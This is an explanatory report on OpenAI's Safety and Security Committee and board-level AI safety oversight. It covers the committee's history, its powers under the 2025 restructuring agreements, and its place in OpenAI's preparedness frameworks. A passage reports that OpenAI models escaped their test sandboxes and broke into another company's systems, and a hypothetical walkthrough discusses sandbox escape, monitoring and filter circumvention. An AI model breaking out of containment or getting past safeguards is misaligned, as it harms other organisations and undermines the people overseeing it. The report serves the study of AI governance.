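# Safety and security committees at frontier AI developers: powers, independence and effect on release decisions

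## What is a board safety committee, and where does it sit in an AI company?

A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee how their company handles the dangers of its products. At a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, those dangers include models that help someone make a biological weapon or that break into computer networks. The best-documented committee is the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. This committee can halt the release of a model. Other developers divide the same job among executives and the full board. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also gives part of it to a trust whose members elect some of the company's directors.

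### Boards, managers and the people they serve

A corporation's managers, led by a chief executive, run it from day to day. The directors, who usually have other jobs, oversee them as a board. Delaware law governs the duties of directors at both OpenAI's company and the nonprofit that controls it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a corporation is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, the board sets long-term plans, hires and fires the top executives, and monitors their work.

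A board can delegate part of its authority to a committee of one or more directors. Within the limits the board sets in writing, the committee can then use the board's powers, except for a few such as changing the bylaws. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a committee's powers from its name. A board can lawfully ask its safety committee just to read reports twice a year, or let it block a product launch. The board can usually take back the authority it delegated, unless it has promised someone outside the company that it won't.

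Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the interests of those they act for before their own. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, an official guide for general readers, divides the duty into loyalty (act in good faith, don't profit from the position) and care (inform yourself before deciding). Judges rarely second-guess directors who meet both, even when the decision turns out badly. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from the company's own staff. Courts expect them to read those reports critically, but generally intervene only over gross negligence. This is an easy standard for a safety committee to meet, since its members could accept a mistaken test report after a reasonable reading without breaching their duty.

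Directors of an ordinary corporation serve its stockholders. They may weigh other people's interests only where doing so also benefits the stockholders financially, a rule set out in Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A director of such a company who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have to argue that a disaster would hurt the business, which is often true. Harm to other people would not be a sufficient reason on its own.

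Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, in which stockholders sued directors who had negotiated a financing that would raise the investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. The judge dismissed the case. He held that directors selling control of a PBC do not have to seek only the best price, and that the law protects a balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested and at least some people of sound judgment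 would approve it.

That protection probably covers a board whether it holds back a model for safety's sake or weighs the same risks and releases it. Few people can challenge the board's balancing in court, because a plaintiff needs 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public whom a model might harm can't sue under this rule unless they own that much stock.

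A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve its charitable purpose, and in California the state's attorney general supervises charitable assets on the public's behalf, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes. (California lawyers call the usual form of charity a "public benefit corporation", but in Delaware the term means a for-profit company.) A nonprofit can also control a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does. It appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries.

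The company's directors would normally have to do the three-way balancing, but OpenAI agreed that on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Delaware News (2025) lists the same commitment among the conditions that Delaware's attorney general secured.

### Staff groups, board committees and outside trusts

An AI company's "safety team", "safety board" and "safety committee" are mostly different people who answer to different bosses, though news coverage can easily make them seem the same.

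Staff groups, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, consist of employees. That group's members are internal leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can accept or reject their recommendations. Staff groups know the models far better than any director will, but management decides whether they exist and who sits on them, so they have no protection of their own against a reorganisation. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI said the team remained.

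A board committee consists of directors, and management answers to the board. OpenAI's committee is unusual because it belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the board of the company whose models it oversees. Its authority over the company comes through a contract.

Outside bodies such as trusts consist of people who are neither managers nor directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main example. Its strongest power is its say over who sits on the board, which works too slowly to have much influence on an imminent release but could matter a great deal over several years.

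*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve developers and found that they use these forms unevenly. On board-level risk committees, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 percent, Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine scored 10 percent or less. On oversight by a body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75 percent and ten companies scored zero. The scores are based only on what companies wrote down, so a developer's board could be more or less active than its documents suggest.

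Most of these companies also seem to lack internal auditors. Without them, a board safety committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) draws on a standard scheme from corporate risk management. Operating teams build the product and own its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors, who are independent of senior management, report directly to the board on whether these arrangements work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks roughly like the specialists. But seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, scored zero on internal audit in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

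### A scale of power

The weakest power a safety body can have is the right to be informed, which means its members receive reports before or after a decision. A body with the right to advise can also make recommendations, which management may ignore. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this advisory role, and the company's leaders can even make decisions without its participation.

When a body has a right to approve, management needs its consent before going ahead. A power to overrule lets the body reverse a decision management has already made, or order something management never proposed. OpenAI's committee has both on paper. The California Attorney General's memorandum provides for an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and lets the committee require extra precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own rules would allow it.

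The power to overrule ranks highest on the scale, but it isn't always more effective than the power to approve. A model that needs the committee's approval stays inside the company until the committee acts, whereas a committee that can only overrule has to act to stop a release. For directors with other jobs, this difference may matter more than the wording of their powers. But an approval right covers only the decisions that someone brings to the committee, and some of the riskiest moments in a model's lifecycle may involve no formal decision.

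### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer is building a model called Larch. Like other frontier developers, it has a safety framework, which is a published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards each level of risk requires. Twelve companies had published one by the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Developers can also use a framework to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

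Larch's developer has modelled its safety rules on the April 2025 version of OpenAI's. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The April 2025 version has two risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

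During training, Larch practises tasks in sandboxes, sealed computing environments that should keep it away from the internet. Engineers test a half-finished copy and forecast that the final model will reach High in cybersecurity. Had they forecast Critical, the rules would require safeguards during development itself, and a halt until the developer had worked out what those safeguards were. (The case is no longer hypothetical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, the company named Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.)

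The staff group can ask for deeper tests at this point, and executives can pause the run. A board committee can order a pause only if its authority covers development as well as release. It would also have to know about the forecast and about any time a model escaped its sandbox. A model can escape and break into other systems without being publicly released. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI models did this during testing in 2026, breaking into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

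Next comes internal deployment, when the developer's own engineers start using Larch to write code, with access to company systems, months before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this as a separate stage. Sandboxes are the main protection during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring take over once staff use the model. Under the April 2025 rules, a model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But Not For Private Gain points out that the separate framework OpenAI wrote in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law applies largely to external deployment. A committee that meets only when a launch is near could miss internal deployment entirely. To step in, its members would need to know which systems Larch can reach and whether monitoring is on.

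Formal testing comes next, starting with automated tests that give a quick indication. If the results are high or unclear, the staff group can call for what OpenAI terms a "deep dive", with outside experts or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of Larch that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The result is still a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The findings go into a Capabilities Report. Directors reading it would want to know both what the testers found and what they had no time to try.

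Larch does reach High, so staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The staff group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. Suppose the group finds that Larch's filters stop most requests for help with cyberattacks but skilled users get around them, and it recommends access for vetted customers only. The executives expect a rival to launch the following week and prefer a general release.

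Under these rules, the executives' decision stands unless someone above them intervenes. Whether the board committee does so depends on the information it receives. In a summary, the executives might describe the filters as effective, which is more or less true. To disagree, the directors need the staff group's original recommendation, the executives' reasons for rejecting it, and enough days before the launch to ask questions. Outside trustees would need much the same information to object in time. But if their main power is over board seats, they may do better to watch how the directors act over several such decisions.

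If Larch is released, the developer publishes a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Under its rules, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results in each risk category, its reasons for deploying the model and, for a model beyond High, information on the safeguards, though it may redact parts. System cards are outsiders' main source of information, but OpenAI does not promise to include what the board's committee asked or whether it disagreed.

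Problems can also appear after release, when a company may have to withdraw a model from customers rather than decline to launch it. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical threshold does not cover withdrawal.

### Three questions for judging a committee

Charters, contracts and agreements with regulators, when public, can show what the committee is allowed to do. Evidence of what it has done is much more limited and comes from testimony, company statements and occasional leaks.

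A committee's effect is the difference between what the company does and what it would have done without the committee. Suppose Larch's committee delays the launch by two weeks. If the engineers needed three weeks to repair the filters anyway, the delay changed nothing. A committee that has never delayed anything might still make a large difference, if executives who expect a refusal fix problems before they ask for approval. From outside, it would look the same as a committee that approves everything.

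## Why did OpenAI create its Safety and Security Committee?

Before OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it had several ways to hold back a dangerous model: a review panel with Microsoft, a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, a written safety framework, and a team researching the long-term risks of AI. Most of these had run into problems by then, and the committee's design addresses only some of those problems.

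### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint review body, not a board of directors. OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, used it to review their most powerful models before release. The two companies set it up in 2021, when no law required it, and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. The review relied on a file in which staff explained how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft described the process in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

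OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy" models above the threshold, which on paper gave it a full right of approval. But the board had no say over whether to train a model, and it could review only what the two companies brought to it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, said in a New York Times report that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft never got the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

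Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. The mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the joint process to 2021. Microsoft had also told Semafor in February 2023 that it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, but that doesn't show what it was testing there two years later.

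Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but later reporting supports it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article about a 2026 trial, presents the deployment of GPT-4 in India as fact and lists it among the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023.

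Even a properly approved release could face objections. *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, a Business Standard summary of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, and that Microsoft went ahead. Kokotajlo complained more generally that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

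### Mira Murati's testimony

In 2024, Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued Altman, the company, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April 2026 (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The trial produced a second account of someone trying to avoid the safety board, this time inside OpenAI.

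In a video deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

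Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account differed from Altman's. AI Directory reports that she sent the model through the board anyway. If she is right, the review took place only because an executive checked with the general counsel herself.

The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that a lawyer for Musk named it while questioning an expert witness on nonprofits. The lawyer went further than Murati, claiming that Altman had released the model with no safety review, which is hard to reconcile with Murati having sent it for one. The expert, who had to assume the lawyer's facts were true, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

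In response to the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI said Musk wanted to damage a competitor of xAI, his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Neither claim addresses what Murati said about the lawyers.

The value of the reviews that did take place is also in some doubt. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI until 2023, testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

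### The board that fired its chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company and could act without waiting for anyone to bring it a model. It had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The only reason the directors gave publicly was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

*OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal blog, lists concerns that reporters later uncovered, including withholding information about the timing of ChatGPT's launch, Altman's personal ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The last of these bears most directly on a safety committee, because directors who don't know which reviews exist can't tell when someone has skipped one.

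Tasha McCauley, another director, similarly testified at the trial that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. She also said that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote.

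Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman. Sutskever changed his mind within days. Murati had complained about Altman, and when he texted her during those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026). She still supported his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Field (2026) judges in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents mostly confuse her own story.

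Employees also had money at stake. Kokotajlo estimated that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of what he owned, and equity like his might have lost much of its value if the company had broken up. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at directors who had explained so little.

Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman soon left the board. Their successors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted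 in haste, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

The crisis can be read as one in which directors with a duty to the mission used their power, and employees and an investor with money at stake took it away from them. Another reading, closer to WilmerHale's, is that the directors had a personal falling-out with their chief executive and handled it badly. These readings overlap more than they seem to, because directors who can't trust what their chief executive tells them about safety reviews also can't properly assess the risks. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side, but employees could still have left together for Microsoft.

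Firing Sam Altman was also a drastic response to what was partly a dispute about the information the board received. Delaying one model for a few weeks threatens far fewer people, so directors with that power are probably more likely to use it and to keep their seats afterwards.

A month after the crisis, OpenAI gave its board the power to reverse executives' safety decisions in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reports that executives would still make these decisions, but the board would receive the same safety reports from staff. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* adds that some critics thought self-regulation was not enough and wanted lawmakers to do more. The board still had no committee dedicated to using its new power.

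### May 2024

OpenAI's fourth safeguard was its specialist staff. In July 2023 the company had announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and planned to give the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023.

Ten months later both leaders resigned. Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return, according to the Sun Journal, and OpenAI announced his departure the day after it launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members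 into other research groups.

The team had no power to stop a release, but when it ended, OpenAI lost a group of people who understood the models, thought about the worst cases and had two senior leaders to speak for them. Directors would then have found it harder to get a second opinion on what the executives told them.

That same month, OpenAI's staff reportedly had one week to run safety tests on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* cites sources who said that OpenAI sent the invitations before the safety team ran its tests. An OpenAI spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. In The Decoder's view, either OpenAI was being reckless or its managers believed the dangers of current models were exaggerated.

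A week may be enough to test a model that resembles one the testers already know. The invitations matter more, because once a company has set the date of the party, the testers know that a bad result would mean cancelling plans. An outside check is most useful in this situation, because directors don't work with the launch team every day. These accounts became public only in July, so they can't explain why OpenAI announced a committee in May, but they suggest that the company had a problem that the resignations alone had not made clear.

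Throughout this period, OpenAI publicly presented its safety work as sound. On May 21, at a summit in Seoul, it joined other companies in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing severe risks. OpenAI wrote then that it believed in a "balanced, scientific approach" with safety measures built in from the outset.

### The first committee

On May 28, 2024, one week after the Seoul summit, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. The company had just begun training its next frontier model and said it welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment".

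Bret Taylor, the chairman of the board, led the committee. Its other directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Altman. D'Angelo had sat on the board that fired Altman. Five employees were also members: Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness; Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems; John Schulman, the head of alignment science; Matt Knight, the head of security; and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June. OpenAI said it would also consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

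Six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI. One was the chief executive, and the other five reported to him, directly or through other managers. The employees brought knowledge of the models that the directors lacked, and a committee of directors alone would have depended on briefings. But most of the committee's members were people whose work needed checking, and an employee who disagreed with a launch would have had to argue against the chief executive in front of him.

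The committee also had little power. It could make recommendations to the full board, but the announcement gave it no authority to stop or delay anything, so on that point it was weaker than the Deployment Safety Board had been. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's processes and safeguards and suggesting improvements. OpenAI promised to tell the public which recommendations it adopted, in a manner "consistent with safety and security".

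Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman's place on the committee could attract scrutiny, given what Leike had just said about the company. (The article has Altman leading the committee, but OpenAI named Taylor as its chair. It also treats the committee as a replacement for the Superalignment team, although one was a group of overseers and the other a group of researchers.)

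Within days, nine current and former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, raised a broader objection to what they called a culture of recklessness and secrecy. In an open letter published in June, they asked AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns anonymously and to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence them. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their equity, and Kokotajlo had refused. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms, and the company dropped them. Kokotajlo doubted that companies could regulate themselves and called for a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to oversee the development of advanced AI.

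No committee of OpenAI's own directors could meet that demand. But the company could address the narrower complaint that its chief executive was helping to oversee himself.

Researchers who worked on the safety of very advanced AI kept leaving OpenAI over the summer. When Fortune (2024) reported the departures in August, a spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". The committee also lost some of its own experts before the 90 days were up, as Madry moved to another job at OpenAI in July and Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

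### The change of September 2024

The 90 days ended in late August. On September 16 OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The board had adopted recommendations in five areas: independent governance, stronger security, more openness, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for the whole company.

When OpenAI remade the committee, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members. OpenAI called it an "independent Board oversight committee" but did not mention or explain Altman's departure. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. That seems right,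 though OpenAI deserves credit for acting on those concerns within four months.

The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to oversee model launches and delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It would approve the new safety framework, including the criteria a model had to meet before launch, and would receive regular reports on models before and after release.

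The committee was an improvement on OpenAI's earlier safety oversight. It could delay a single model, a far smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. It could also act on its concerns, which the Superalignment team could not, and it did not share its authority with a business partner eager to launch, as the Deployment Safety Board did.

The new design did less to ensure that the committee received reliable information. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the 2023 board had fallen out with the chief executive over whether it could believe him. OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which would help if they felt free to contradict their managers. Removing the five employees made the committee formally more independent but took away its most direct source of technical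 knowledge. Kolter was now the only member whose main work was in machine learning research.

The wording also left the committee's own authority unclear. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman. The announcement did not specify whether the committee's four directors could delay a model if the rest of the board wanted to release it.

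OpenAI gave one example of the committee's work, a review of the criteria for launching o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and of the results of its safety tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on September 12, four days before it announced the changes, so Altman may well have still been on the committee when it reviewed the model before release.

In a February 2025 progress report for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) again said the committee could delay a release. That power still came from OpenAI's own board, which could have withdrawn it. Outsiders gained more control over it only in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of their terms for OpenAI's restructuring.

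## What can OpenAI's committee order, and who can enforce its powers?

Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, a safety committee of the nonprofit would have had little to oversee. The nonprofit would have funded work in health care, education and science, and would have had no more control over the business than any minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware pushed OpenAI to change the plan. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on her review and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

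The final terms of OpenAI's restructuring are in two documents from October 2025, California's memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit and Delaware's Statement of No Objection. They keep the committee at the nonprofit and let it halt a release. The extent of any further authority depends partly on documents that OpenAI has not published.

### How the nonprofit controls the company

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors owned the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

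The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, the Class N shares, whose holder alone appoints the company's directors. Its 26 percent stake would not normally give it control. The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. Not For Private Gain explains that the other stockholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes had followed the stakes at closing, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation would have taken about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Investors could therefore remove a few directors, with difficulty, but the Foundation would choose the replacements.

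The Class N shares also carry vetoes. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. The committee's powers do not depend on these shares under the memorandum, but without them the Foundation couldn't replace directors and would find it much harder to enforce those powers.

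According to *OpenAI Report Card*, all but two of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined both the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026.

### What the agreements promise

Paragraphs 8 to 11 of California's memorandum set out the committee's position, and paragraphs 6 to 9 of Delaware's statement match them.

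Paragraph 8 concerns the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. The rule is in the article on the company's public benefit, and the company can't amend that article without the Foundation's approval.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a useful model quickly serves that mission better than another month of testing. Under the rule, directors can't consider the money stockholders would lose from a delay, but they still decide for themselves how to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

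The Foundation is also a stockholder, with a 26 percent stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. On a strict reading of the rule, the committee has to ignore the Foundation's financial gain because it is a stockholder's gain. On a looser reading, the committee could count the medical research the money would pay for as part of the mission. The strict reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, but the memorandum does not settle the question.

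Paragraph 9 requires the Foundation and the company to put the committee's "effective approval right" into a contract. "Effective" could mean that the company needs the committee's consent before it acts, or only that the committee has some reliable way to block an action. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders know little about that practice.

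The same paragraph preserves the powers that the nonprofit's board gave the committee in a written consent on September 15, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the remade committee. The memorandum quotes one of them, the power to oversee safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The word "development" extends the committee's oversight to models that OpenAI has not released.

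Paragraph 10 gives the chair the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He can't vote, but he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about the safety and security of AI. This prevents the company from telling its board about a danger without also telling the chair, though management could still withhold the information from both.

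Paragraph 11 of the memorandum gives the committee itself the power to require "mitigation measures", including a halt to a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit. OpenAI's 2024 announcement did not make clear whether the committee itself held this power.

In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett called this a "pretty active role" for the committee. He added that much would depend on who sat on it and how active they were.

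### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

The committee is mostly not involved in the process its powers apply to. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes most of the technical judgments. It approves the accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses whether the safeguards are good enough. In doubtful cases, it also decides whether the framework covers a model.

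The group sends its recommendations to "Leadership", OpenAI's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. Leadership then decides whether to deploy the model and accept any remaining risk.

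The committee comes last, with "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions and require reports and information from Leadership. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, the board was to receive the same safety reports as the executives. Under the 2025 version, the committee may have to request them from Leadership, whose decisions it is checking, rather than from the Safety Advisory Group.

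Under the framework, Leadership decides and the board may then reverse the decision, whereas under the memorandum the company needs the committee's approval. The memorandum should prevail because it is the later document and legally binds the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial, which mentions a "final review" of models. This suggests that the committee does look at major models before they launch. But Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not updated the framework since the restructuring. The framework still describes one OpenAI with one board and does not mention the committee's power to demand precautions below the thresholds.

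The difference could matter if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, because the framework then lets OpenAI lower its own. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The framework gives the committee no specific part in this decision. But under the memorandum, lowering a safeguard looks like a clear example of a company action on safety, so the committee should be able to refuse it.

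Amendments to the framework follow the same process, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and Leadership decides. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would approve the company's safety framework, but the 2025 text gives the committee no separate vote on changes.

### The 2026 framework and the missing revision

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

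The new framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as risk categories.

In other ways the new framework promises less. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of the Critical threshold almost word for word but leaves out the duty to halt development. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and doubts OpenAI's commitment to the parts left out. A less damning explanation, which could also be true, is that California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so the company's lawyers had good reason to include only what the law requires. OpenAI's stricter promises are in the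 Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce.

The new framework gives the committee no additional power over releases. The committee receives material updates "for oversight", not for approval. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, also receives them and oversees the risks for European purposes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. It is unclear whether that reference would let California penalise OpenAI for bypassing the committee.

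OpenAI does not seem to have revised the substance of either document since. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, recorded only formatting changes to the new framework's web page on September 9.

The lack of a new Preparedness Framework is more serious, because OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a Critical model in the 2025 version. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according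 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

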